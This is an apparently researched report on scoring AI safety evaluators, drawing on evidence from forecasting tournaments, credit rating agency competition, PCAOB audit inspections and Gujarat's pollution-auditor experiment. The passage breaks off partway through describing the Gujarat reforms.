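Experts who use vague language can still be scored, though it is hard. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy described an early plan of Tetlock's to convert prominent pundits' vague predictions into numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, did this with 41 intelligence reports, extracting 99 predictions and asking experienced analysts what probability the reports implied for each. The agencies' internal prediction market was closer to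 the truth than those probabilities by an average of 0.114, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same method would work on AI evaluators' published reports. If readers inferred very different probabilities from the same passage, that would show the report hadn't made a clear prediction. Evaluators could avoid misinterpretation by stating their own probabilities.

Experts who stayed out might still have reason to call a comparison unfair. A published reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), objected that people in the market had chosen to make forecasts and may have been unusually good at it. Market participants also got clear feedback on their accuracy, while analysts writing reports for policymakers often faced deadlines and might have no chance to update their predictions.

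### Agencies that paid for forecasts and barely used them

Unlike the commentators who refused scoring, the intelligence agencies funded both IARPA's contest and the internal market, but they made little use of the results. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited it. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

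Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the obstacles. Sixty percent gave answers related to bureaucratic politics, 56% to a lack of interest in probabilities, and 48% to doubts or ignorance about how accurate the forecasts were. Bureaucratic politics includes experts' fear of losing influence, but also institutional problems, such as IARPA being a research agency that couldn't find another agency willing to run the market permanently, so the 60% is not the share of interviewees who blamed status. The answers are also only indirect evidence of why the old forecasting programmes failed, because the main question asked how to make new ones last.

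Private organisations have had similar trouble. Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, writes in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments to organisations* that few have set up such markets or tournaments, and most of those that did have abandoned them. A government could likewise pay to have AI evaluators scored and still keep hiring the most familiar ones.

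### Good Judgment as the established supplier

The Good Judgment Project led to a company, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses. The company is now the incumbent, with AI models as the entrants. In 2026 it behaved very differently from the commentators.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI models with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a public leaderboard. In March, four Google DeepMind models scored above the superforecasters' median on the leaderboard's preliminary table. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argued that the comparison was unreliable because the newer models had answered different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024. The superforecasters had also worked quickly and without their usual teams. About eight had answered each question, compared with at least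 16 in a typical paid project.

Superforecasters still led the main table in April, so Good Judgment was not simply making excuses for losing. On questions about real-world events, superforecasters scored 80.3 and the best AI model scored 75.8, where 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect. AI models have improved since then, so the lead may have shrunk or disappeared.

Good Judgment also asked for a better test. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch invited Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers to a direct contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules. He described the response so far as "crickets".

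Good Judgment's case best fits the theory's prediction for a strong incumbent whose buyers distrust refusals. The company built its reputation by winning a contest, so customers would probably be suspicious if it avoided another. It may also be responding to the entrants' good scores, which threaten it more than Flack's scores threatened Friedman because AI models provide a similar product.

But the invitation does not prove confidence. A public challenge carries little risk until someone accepts it, and Hatch wants the contest to cover subjects such as geopolitics, where he expects AI to do worse. The developers' silence is also weak evidence about their models, since forecasting is only a small part of what they sell. Good Judgment could make its offer more convincing by letting a neutral organiser choose the questions.

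### Why the winner may not be the best forecaster

The most accurate forecaster can lose even an honest tournament. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The best forecasters knew the true probabilities almost exactly, while the worst were typically wrong by 30 percentage points. The winner most likely ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best never won.

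Suppose 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total Brier score of 25, where lower is better. A worse forecaster who randomly says 40% or 60% scores 26 on average, but has about a 15% chance of beating 25 by luck. With hundreds of such forecasters, some will almost certainly beat the perfect one.

The effect weakened when Aldous made even the best forecasters less accurate. He also assumed that forecasters make independent mistakes, whereas real forecasters often share evidence and biases. When only two forecasters competed, one who was typically wrong by 10 points beat one who was typically wrong by 15 about three times in four.

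This paradox is a smaller problem for AI evaluators because there are few of them. It also affects forecasts more than detection rates. A forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% gets a better score about half the time, but missing a planted flaw never improves an evaluator's detection rate.

### When prizes reward misreporting

The Brier score encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters care about their average score. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out that forecasters have a reason to distort their probabilities when only the top few places win money.

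Suppose 100 forecasters all correctly believe that each of five independent events has an 80% chance of happening. If 99 of them say 80% for every event and one says 100%, the one who exaggerates has the worst expected score. But about a third of the time all five events happen, and that forecaster wins outright. If all 100 had said 80%, they would have tied, and each would have had only a one-in-100 chance of winning the tie-break.

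Forecasters can also improve their average score by avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen showed that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. An AI evaluator could do the same by turning down models whose safety is hard to judge. Head-to-head scoring, unlike a public track record, prevents this because every evaluator is given the same models.

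Prizes can discourage cooperation too. One leading forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had started commenting less, especially in contests with cash prizes, because sharing information helped their rivals. The problem would be worse in AI safety, where a new way to find dangerous flaws is useful to every evaluator. Paying every participant and naming no winner would reduce both problems.

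### Safety judgments that never resolve

The biggest difference between forecasting and AI evaluation is that most forecasts in a tournament soon turn out to be right or wrong, while a judgment that a model is safe may never be settled. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Probability Conflation* that tournaments are incompatible with the methods used to assess rare, extreme risks.

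Suppose each of ten models has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. One evaluator correctly says 2% each time, while a complacent one says 0.1%. There is an 82% chance that no disaster happens, in which case the complacent evaluator gets the better Brier score. The score also doesn't measure how much damage a disaster would do.

A correct warning can also look wrong for years. Tetlock described an expert who predicted in 1992 that Russia and Ukraine would be at war by 1997, particularly over Crimea. The expert scored terribly, but much of the prediction came true in 2014.

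Other warnings prevent the events they predict. IARPA partly dealt with this by asking what would happen if the government chose a particular policy. An evaluator could similarly estimate the chance that someone will bypass a safeguard if the developer releases the model unchanged. But if the developer then improves the safeguard, nobody can score the estimate.

Tetlock proposed breaking large, vague questions into groups of small ones with clear answers. An AI evaluator could predict, for example, whether a second evaluator will find a serious flaw that it missed. Tetlock thought 50 answers over a year would give a forecaster reasonable feedback on their accuracy. This would help an evaluator learn how good its judgment is, but Aldous's simulations suggest that even 100 questions are often too few to rank good forecasters reliably.

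## Credit rating agencies and the competition that made ratings worse

Credit rating agencies get most of their income from the borrowers they judge, which makes them the closest precedent for an AI evaluator that charges developers. The commentators who declined Tetlock's contest didn't depend for their income on the governments they made predictions about. Ratings are easier to check than an AI evaluator's work because they are predictions about repayment, which can eventually be compared with actual defaults. Economists can therefore measure whether ratings improved when a competitor entered the market. They have found that ratings improved in some cases and got worse in others, and the result seems to depend largely on who paid the new agency.

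### Ratings that borrowers pay for

Companies and governments borrow by issuing bonds. Investors who can't study every issuer rely on ratings, which run from AAA, the safest, down to D for default. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) traces the business to 1909, when John Moody founded an agency that sold investors its ratings of American railroad bonds. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging issuers, partly because photocopiers let investors read the ratings without paying. A typical fee is $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million bond. Issuers often learn the likely rating before they decide whether to pay for its publication, so an agency that gives bad news may lose part of its fee.

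American regulators have restricted banks' holdings of poorly rated bonds since the 1930s. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, began to recognise certain agencies and count only their ratings for its own rules. To be recognised, an agency had to be nationally known, which was hard for a newcomer to achieve without recognition. Around 2010, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) each had about 40% of the market and Fitch about 15%.

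The agencies said their reputations kept them honest. In 1995, a former Moody's executive called preserving the agency's track record "our bread and butter". This is Klein and Leffler's theory applied to ratings, and it has some support. Penn State describes research that found agencies were much less likely to misrate risky companies that later went bankrupt, apparently because they gave those companies to their best analysts. An agency has the most to lose on such companies, because a failure is likely and would be widely noticed.

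But all three large agencies still rated the energy company Enron as a safe investment a few days before its bankruptcy in 2001. Their worst failure was in structured products, which banks made by pooling loans, such as mortgages, and dividing the pool into safer and riskier slices. About 60% of these products had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1% of ordinary corporate bonds. Fitch's model assumed that house prices would keep rising. When prices fell, Moody's alone downgraded more than 36,000 slices.

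### When a good reputation is worth spending

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) asked in *Rating the raters* whether fear of losing its reputation is enough to keep a rating agency honest. In their model, investors don't know whether an agency always tells the truth or does so only when that is profitable. An agency with a better reputation can charge more for a high rating, but it earns nothing from a low one because the issuer then abandons the project. An opportunistic agency therefore rates accurately until investors trust it, and later inflates its ratings.

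Reputation keeps this agency honest only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. Otherwise it is sometimes too lenient, and always when its reputation is good enough. The agency with the best reputation may therefore be the least reliable, which is a serious problem for buyers who choose by reputation. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if most of its income came from favourable reports on frontier models. One with substantial grants or other clients would have less reason to please any developer.

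*The Credit Ratings Game*, by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), makes the agency's choice more explicit. The issuer sees the proposed rating and buys it only if it is good. If the agency has given a good rating against its own evidence and the product defaults, investors discover this and ignore the agency from then on. An agency that has found a bad product will inflate the rating if

fee > chance of exposure × value of future profits.

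For example, suppose an agency earns a $100,000 fee by inflating a rating but loses future profits worth $5 million if it is exposed. If the chance of exposure is 1%, its expected loss is only $50,000, so it inflates the rating. At 5% it expects to lose $250,000 and tells the truth. Inflation is therefore most tempting in a boom, when few products default. It is also more likely when many investors take ratings at face value, because their trust raises the price of a good rating. Rules that require pension funds to buy highly rated bonds can make even professional investors take ratings at face value. The chance of exposure is probably low for AI evaluators too.

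Bolton and colleagues also found that a second agency can make things worse even if both are honest, because the issuer can hide the rating it dislikes. Suppose each agency mistakenly gives a bad product a good rating 20% of the time. If there are two agencies and their mistakes are independent, the issuer gets at least one good rating 36% of the time. Trusting investors, unlike sophisticated ones, don't wonder why the other rating is missing.

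If the issuer had to publish both ratings, investors would see two good ratings for a bad product only 4% of the time, and conflicting ratings 32% of the time. In the model, requiring issuers to buy ratings from both agencies is better than letting them choose. A second opinion is useful only if the client can't suppress it. The same applies to verifier shopping in AI, where a developer looks for the evaluator likely to give the most favorable verdict.

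The problem gets worse when the thing being rated is harder to judge. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models issuers who see several ratings and publish only the most favourable. Agencies largely agree about simple assets, so issuers gain little by shopping around. Agencies disagree more about complex assets, and the published ratings are then too high on average even though no agency has lied. AI evaluators use such different methods that a developer could probably find similar variation among them.

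In 2008 the three large agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay for their initial analysis of structured products whatever the result. Apollo's refusal of work where payment depends on the outcome has the same purpose. Bolton and colleagues concluded that upfront payment removes the reason to inflate ratings but doesn't stop issuers from hiding them. It may also lead agencies to do as little work as possible, since they get the fee regardless. Somebody then has to check the quality of the analysis, which scoring would do.

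### What happened when Fitch grew

The main evidence that competition can harm ratings comes from Fitch's expansion. Fitch's share of bond ratings in the typical American industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how ratings by Moody's and S&P changed across industries between 1995 and 2006 (*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, 2011).

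They found three signs of decline where Fitch's share was higher:

- **More generous ratings.** An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A- to A, for about one company in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when they compared each company with itself and allowed for changes in its finances.
- **Less information for investors.** Bond prices imply a yield, the return that investors demand for the risk. The link between ratings and yields was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch had a large share (31%) than where it had a small one (13%).
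- **Worse predictions of default.** Where Fitch's share was small, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. Where Fitch's share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

The last result depends on fewer than 200 defaults, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Fitch also chose where to expand, so this wasn't an experiment. Becker and Milbourn checked several other explanations and found that Fitch didn't grow faster in industries that were borrowing more, or in those where accounting data made defaults hard to predict. The bonds Fitch rated tended to have lower ratings from its rivals, so Fitch hadn't simply attracted the safest borrowers.

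Later research disputes part of the finding and suggests that competition for clients can make ratings worse but doesn't always. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and found no relation between its market share and inflated ratings after allowing for hidden differences between industries. Jeon and Lovo cite research which found that S&P applied stricter standards than A. M. Best when it entered the market for insurance companies' ratings, which A. M. Best had dominated. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers governments' ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after the Canadian agency DBRS did.

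Becker and Milbourn think the most likely cause of the decline is that competition reduced the future income that a good reputation brings, which gave the incumbents less reason to protect their reputations. Issuers couldn't easily have caused the decline by hiding ratings, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays.

Scoring AI evaluators would also reduce the premium that a trusted name earns, but it would make careless work easier to detect. The evaluator in the earlier example saves £300,000 by doing one job carelessly. If it earns a reputation premium of £300,000 a year and the interest rate is 10%, its reputation is worth £3 million. A one-in-ten chance of exposure then means an expected loss of £300,000, just enough to keep it careful. If rivals cut the premium to £100,000, the reputation is worth £1 million and the expected loss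 falls to £100,000, so the evaluator does careless work. If a public test cuts the premium by the same amount but raises the chance of exposure to one in two, the expected loss is £500,000, and careful work still pays.

### What happened when investors paid the rival

S&P responded very differently to the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which charges investors instead of issuers. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...?* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. The data included 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest.

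Xia measured credit risk with a standard model that estimates each company's chance of default. S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to this risk once Egan-Jones also covered the company. Investors also paid more attention to S&P, since share or bond prices reacted more strongly in the three days around a downgrade. Xia found no comparable change for upgrades.

Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen ones that were already attracting more scrutiny. But S&P seemed to respond only when Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. If S&P had been reacting to greater scrutiny or copying its rival, it should also have responded when Egan-Jones's rating was higher. It seems more likely that S&P worried about being seen as too generous. Something similar happened in China, where agencies that charge issuers became more willing to downgrade companies that an investor-paid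 agency also covered.

Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demanded higher yields from companies whose issuer-paid ratings were more favourable than their investor-paid ones. This made a flattering rating worth less to the company that had paid for it. Some companies with favourable ratings borrowed from better-informed lenders instead of selling public bonds, which would also have left the agencies with fewer bonds to rate.

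Fitch often rated the same bonds as Moody's and S&P, so a second opinion can't be enough by itself to keep ratings accurate. But Fitch wanted issuers' business and had little to gain by showing that a rival's ratings were too generous. Egan-Jones had to persuade investors that its ratings contained information that the free ones didn't. By this reasoning, two AI evaluators that both hope for a developer's next contract may examine the same model without putting much pressure on each other. An evaluator working for insurers would have a stronger reason to point out what the developer's evaluator missed.

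The rival doesn't need to be more accurate for this to work. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) finds that neither investor-paid nor issuer-paid ratings are consistently more accurate. S&P was more accurate than the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones, while Fitch was about as accurate as Egan-Jones or less so. An AI evaluator with a modest detection rate could likewise expose some flaws that a stronger rival missed, as long as it didn't miss all of them too.

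Investors still haven't replaced the issuer-paid agencies. In *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, Bongaerts (2019) argues that this is because some investors free-ride on others who pay for ratings, and those who pay can't recover the fee if they decide not to buy the bond. Investor-paid ratings are more accurate in the model, but they reduce total welfare because two agencies do much of the same work. Comparing AI evaluators would also duplicate work, which is a reason to repeat only a sample of their evaluations.

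### Statistics that anyone can read

Rating agencies have public track records, which AI evaluators lack. Since 2007 the SEC has required the agencies it recognises to publish how many borrowers at each rating level later defaulted and how often ratings changed. After the financial crisis Congress asked for statistics that investors could compare across agencies, and in 2014 the SEC set the reporting periods at one, three and ten years.

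These figures are less like head-to-head scoring than they look, because agencies don't all rate the same borrowers. Even when they do, the default rate at one rating level can mislead. If one agency calls 100 companies safe and one of them defaults, its default rate is 1%. If a second agency calls the same 100 and another 50 safe, and three of the 150 default, its rate is 2%. The first agency looks better, but it denied a safe rating to 48 companies that repaid their debts. A reader would need to check the default rates at lower levels too, much as a buyer of AI evaluations needs both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

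It can also take a long time to learn whether a rating was right, because an agency may first rate a bond ten or twenty years before the borrower has to repay it. In Becker and Milbourn's data, no company in the top two rating categories defaulted within three years, so default statistics couldn't be used to compare agencies in the categories where many cautious investors most needed a comparison.

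A track record can even protect incumbents, because a new agency has none to publish. In Jeon and Lovo's model, an honest entrant struggles to build a track record because investors refuse to fund a project it rates badly, so nobody learns whether the rating was right. AI evaluators have the same problem when a warning stops a release, but a test with planted flaws would still let an entrant prove its skill.

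There is little sign that the statistics changed which agencies issuers hired. The three largest still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings from recognised agencies, as they did in 2008. Two smaller agencies, DBRS and Kroll, have taken substantial business from them in mortgage securities, but regulation, anger about the crisis and more generous ratings could all have contributed.

Even a perfect score might not have helped an agency much, because issuers choose which agency to hire. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, studied S&P after a procedural mistake shut it out of much of the market for securities backed by commercial property loans. S&P then eased its standards compared with other agencies and was hired for more deals, though it regained only part of its business. The timing suggests leniency helped S&P win clients back, even though it had good reason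 to show that it was careful.

### The attempt to take the choice away from issuers

If clients prefer leniency, publishing scores may do less than changing who chooses the rater. Demos, an American think tank, argued that reform should begin by ending issuers' freedom to pick their raters. Senator Charles Schumer had compared the existing system to letting students pay for their grades.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have done this for structured products. Issuers would still have paid, but a new board would have chosen the agency for the first rating, and it could have based that choice on agencies' past accuracy. Agencies would then have had a direct financial reason to be right, rather than to please the issuer in the hope of being chosen again. Issuers could still have bought additional ratings from agencies they liked.

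S&P objected that assigning work to agencies would give them less reason to compete and improve their models, and would make their ratings more alike. This is a fair objection to purely random assignment, which the Indian state of Gujarat used for pollution auditors. It is weaker against a system that gives more work to accurate agencies, although agencies might all copy whichever method had scored well recently. Critics also feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved. That could happen with AI evaluators too, if a government body assigned them to developers.

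The amendment didn't survive negotiations with the House of Representatives. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea first. As Jeon and Lovo explain, the SEC was then supposed to consider Franken's system thoroughly and adopt it unless it found a better one, but the law also let the SEC judge what the public interest required. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but it didn't set up the board. One alternative in the study would have required issuers to get a second rating from an agency owned by investors, much like the arrangement that seemed to improve S&P's ratings.

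The Act also removed many references to ratings from federal rules. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, see those rules as a bigger problem than issuers' payments, because reputation can keep ratings sound without such rules. If an investor needs a AAA rating to satisfy a regulator, the rating is worth buying even if nobody trusts it. This may explain why the large agencies kept their position after the crisis damaged their reputations.

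### What the established agencies gained

The three incumbents probably gained from the failure of Franken's plan. They had nearly the whole market, so almost any system that ignored issuers' preferences would have sent some of their work to smaller agencies, which could then have built track records. Ratings earned Moody's alone about $1.8 billion in 2007, more than three-quarters of its revenue.

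The gain may have been smaller than this suggests. The plan covered only first ratings of structured products, a market that had shrunk after the crisis. S&P might also have done well under a formula that rewarded accuracy, if its lead over Egan-Jones on corporate bonds had carried over to structured products. Nobody ran the system, so we can't tell how much business each incumbent would have lost, or whether the most accurate of them would have lost any.

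The agencies accept some scoring, since they publish their default rates, and they have kept most of their business while doing so. But they avoided a system in which a poor score would automatically lose them work. An AI evaluator could similarly accept a public test at little risk if developers went on choosing evaluators for other reasons.

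## Auditors whose work is checked again in the United States and Gujarat

Rating agencies publish their default rates, and borrowers keep hiring them. Similarly, a regulator inspects audits of American listed companies and publishes the faults it finds, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists arranged checks on pollution auditors and also changed who hired them and how they were paid, and false reports fell by about 80%.

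### How American inspections work

American audit firms used to check one another through peer review, in which each firm chose another to examine its work every three years. In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) counted only ten adverse opinions in 1,982 reviews. In December 2001 Deloitte gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, which soon afterwards admitted shredding documents about its client Enron. Congress responded to Enron and other scandals by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The PCAOB employs its own inspectors, so audit firms can't choose who examines them.

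The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have at least 100 listed clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and review the work behind them. The most serious findings are that a firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on a company's accounts or financial controls. The most widely used score is the percentage of inspected audits with such a finding, often called the deficiency rate.

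A deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. An auditor might check too few invoices and still reach the right conclusion, or check plenty and miss a fraud. Lennox and Pittman cite research on 316 early inspection reports on small audit firms, of which only 22 disclosed that the inspection had led a client to correct its accounts. The deficiency rate measures how well auditors support their conclusions, not how often they miss something. A similar inspection of an AI evaluator could show that the evaluator had run too few tests to justify a clean report, but not whether the model had a flaw.

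### Why the published rates are not a fair ranking

DeFond and Lennox point out in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) that inspectors tend to pick risky audits rather than choosing at random. Two equally careful firms could therefore get different rates because one has riskier clients. The PCAOB also began with firms that looked weak. Of the firms it inspected in 2004 that had already been peer reviewed, 12% had received an unfavourable opinion, compared with none of those it inspected in 2006 or 2007.

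Counting faults alone would be even more misleading. In Lennox and Pittman's data, reports on firms with one listed client disclosed an average of 0.5 serious weaknesses, compared with 10.5 for firms with at least 100. Inspectors typically spent four days at a smaller firm and five months at a large one, so they had far more time to find faults at the large firms. Dividing the faults by a firm's total number of clients would instead favor large firms, because inspectors look at only a small share of their audits.

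Inspectors also check too few audits to rank similar firms. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, compares the 2025 results of the four largest firms. KPMG had the highest deficiency rate at 13%, while Ernst & Young's was 5%. Inspectors checked 64 audits at each firm, so about eight were deficient at KPMG and three at Ernst & Young. By the formula used earlier for planted flaws, they would need to check about 200 audits per firm to detect such a gap reliably.

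Inspectors' standards may also change over time. The combined rate for the Big Four was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. Kramer calculates that chance would almost never produce such a large fall, but can't tell whether the firms improved or the regulator became more lenient. Since Donald Trump returned to office, the SEC has cut the budget of the PCAOB, which it supervises, and replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, and Kramer quotes a law firm's advice that there had "never been a better time" to do so.

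Kramer admits that the suspicion of leniency is speculative, and the firms had been improving before the board changed. In October, PCAOB staff reported continued improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). But inspectors' own figures would also improve if they became more lenient. Planted flaws would largely avoid this problem in AI evaluation, because the organiser decides what counts as a correct answer before the test begins.

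### Whether clients react to the reports

Lennox and Pittman examined how audit firms fared in the year after each of 545 inspection reports from 2005 to 2007. If clients wanted careful auditors and trusted the reports, firms should have gained clients after good reports and lost them after bad ones.

| Serious weaknesses in the report | Firms that gained clients overall | Firms with no change | Firms that lost clients overall |
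|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 68% | 11% |
| One | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Several | 32% | 34% | 34% |

Firms with several weaknesses both lost and gained clients more often, because they tended to be larger and had more clients coming and going. After allowing for size and earlier trends, Lennox and Pittman found no significant link between a firm's report and its later client gains or losses.

The study could have missed a small effect. Only ten of the reports concerned Big Four firms, so the study provides little evidence about the best-known auditors. On average, the reports came out more than eight months after the inspections, when some of their information may have been out of date.

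Earlier research by Lennox and a colleague, however, found that under the old system of peer review, firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after unfavourable ones. Peer reviewers gave each firm an overall verdict and disclosed weaknesses in its quality control, meaning its procedures for keeping audits up to standard. PCAOB reports contain no overall verdict, and the law keeps criticisms of quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Lennox and Pittman concluded that these omissions explain why clients ignored the new reports.

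Peer reviews affected business, so firms had a reason to avoid bad ones. Of 26 firms that received an unfavourable opinion, 18 (69%) had a different reviewer for their next review, compared with 32% of the other firms. Once PCAOB inspections began, many firms left the peer review programme, and those with the worst reviews were more likely to leave. Firms with at least 100 listed clients were more likely to stay.

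This is close to what disclosure theory predicts. Weak firms avoided a test whose results mattered, while large firms with reputations to protect kept taking it. Some firms may have left because they thought a second inspection unnecessary, but that doesn't explain why the worst ones left most readily. An AI evaluator's size or fame is therefore a poor guide to whether it would refuse scoring, and the result it expects may matter more.

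Clients also seem to react to punishment. In December 2007 the PCAOB fined Deloitte $1 million over its audit of the drug company Ligand, the first time it had disciplined a Big Four firm. Researchers found that Deloitte then had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than its three main rivals, and its fees grew more slowly. They found no difference in audit quality between the firms, either before or after the fine. A fine for a particular failure is easier to understand than a list of technical faults, but this was only one case.

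Clients who react to an auditor's inspection findings don't always want better audits. In a thesis at Bocconi University, Mert found that some clients dismissed their auditors after inspection findings related to the clients' own misconduct. The dismissals helped these clients avoid lawsuits, at least for a while. Similarly, a developer with something to hide could use an evaluator's poor score as an excuse to replace the evaluator when it is getting close to finding a flaw.

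### Whether auditors improve anyway

Inspections can change auditors' behaviour even if clients ignore the reports. DeFond and Lennox found that when inspectors reported more faults in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions on its clients' controls. Many of those opinions went to clients whose accounts contained errors, which suggests the auditors had become more careful, not just more negative.

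Smaller firms' results also improved. The PCAOB reported serious faults in 36% of the audits it inspected at these firms from 2004 to 2006, and in 28% from 2007 to 2010. This evidence is weaker because inspectors started with firms that had bad peer reviews. Later groups would probably have looked better even if no firm had improved.

These results don't show that publication caused the improvement, because the PCAOB can also fine audit firms or bar them from auditing listed companies, and it discusses its findings with them privately. An AI evaluator inspected by a body without such powers might have less reason to change.

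### The rule on audit firms' metrics

Inspection reports describe faults in finished audits. In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that would also have required firms to report standard figures about how they work. These included partners' and managers' involvement in audits, staff workload, training hours and staff retention, according to PrimeGlobal's *Regulatory rollbacks in US auditing*. Investor advocates had long asked for consistent information to use when voting on a company's choice of auditor, according to Thomson Reuters' *In a win for audit firms, PCAOB withdraws transparency rules*.

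Most of these figures measure effort and staffing. Like AEF-1, the standard that AI evaluators wrote for their own work, they don't cover accuracy.

The rule never took effect. It needed the SEC's approval, and the PCAOB withdrew it on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Withdraws Proposed Rules on Firm and Engagement Metrics* cites a Bloomberg Law report that the board wanted to be sure the SEC would support any final version. *PCAOB Pulls Rules on Audit Firm Metrics* (Bramwell, 2025) describes the withdrawal as a victory for opponents, including many of the largest audit firms and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The election helped the firms, so the case doesn't show that they could have stopped the rule by themselves.

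The AICPA argued that the rule might drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing listed companies, according to WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025). This is plausible if much of the cost of collecting the figures is the same for every firm. Suppose that fixed part is $100,000 a year. It would come to $20,000 per client for a firm with five listed clients, but only $100 per client for a firm with 1,000. Scoring can therefore hurt entrants as well as incumbents.

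But large firms would have gained from a rule that drove out their smaller competitors, so their opposition suggests that they expected the rule to harm them too. They may have feared unfavourable comparisons, disliked the expense, or worried that investors would use the figures in lawsuits. Their opposition alone doesn't show which reason mattered most.

The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026), which represents firms that audit listed companies, objected on different grounds, arguing that the metrics may have limited value outside discussions with audit committees, the company directors who oversee the auditor. Context does matter, since long hours could mean that an audit was thorough or that the team was understaffed. But audit committees could compare firms more easily if all firms calculated the figures the same way. CAQ's argument is therefore a better reason to keep the figures private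 than to do without standard figures.

On 23 June 2026, the PCAOB asked for public comments on its priorities, including whether to revisit the metrics. Investor advocates had supported the earlier version and audit firms had criticised it, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists the metrics as a research project that includes more discussions with audit firms. The board updated its agendas around the start of October, as Hagy (2026) reports in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, but American firms still don't have to publish the metrics. Britain's regulator published data on audit firm metrics in 2026, according to CAQ (2026).

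The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, also plans to overhaul the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*), and the PCAOB has proposed focusing them on quality control. This could make them more useful to the firms, since one bad procedure can damage hundreds of audits. But most criticism of quality control is confidential by law, so the public might learn less about how firms compare. Lennox and Pittman's results suggest that clients would use this information.

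### How Gujarat's pollution auditors worked before the experiment

In Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit an environmental audit each year. Auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the air and water, and send their results to the factory and the state regulator. From 1996 the factories hired and paid the auditors. As safeguards, the rules barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports.

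Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards had failed. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

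Repeat measurements confirmed this. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in their boiler emissions, but only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

An auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business from polluters. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues likewise expect auditors chosen by AI developers to be lenient, because the auditors want to be hired again.

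### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of them in a new system that differed from the old one in four ways:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
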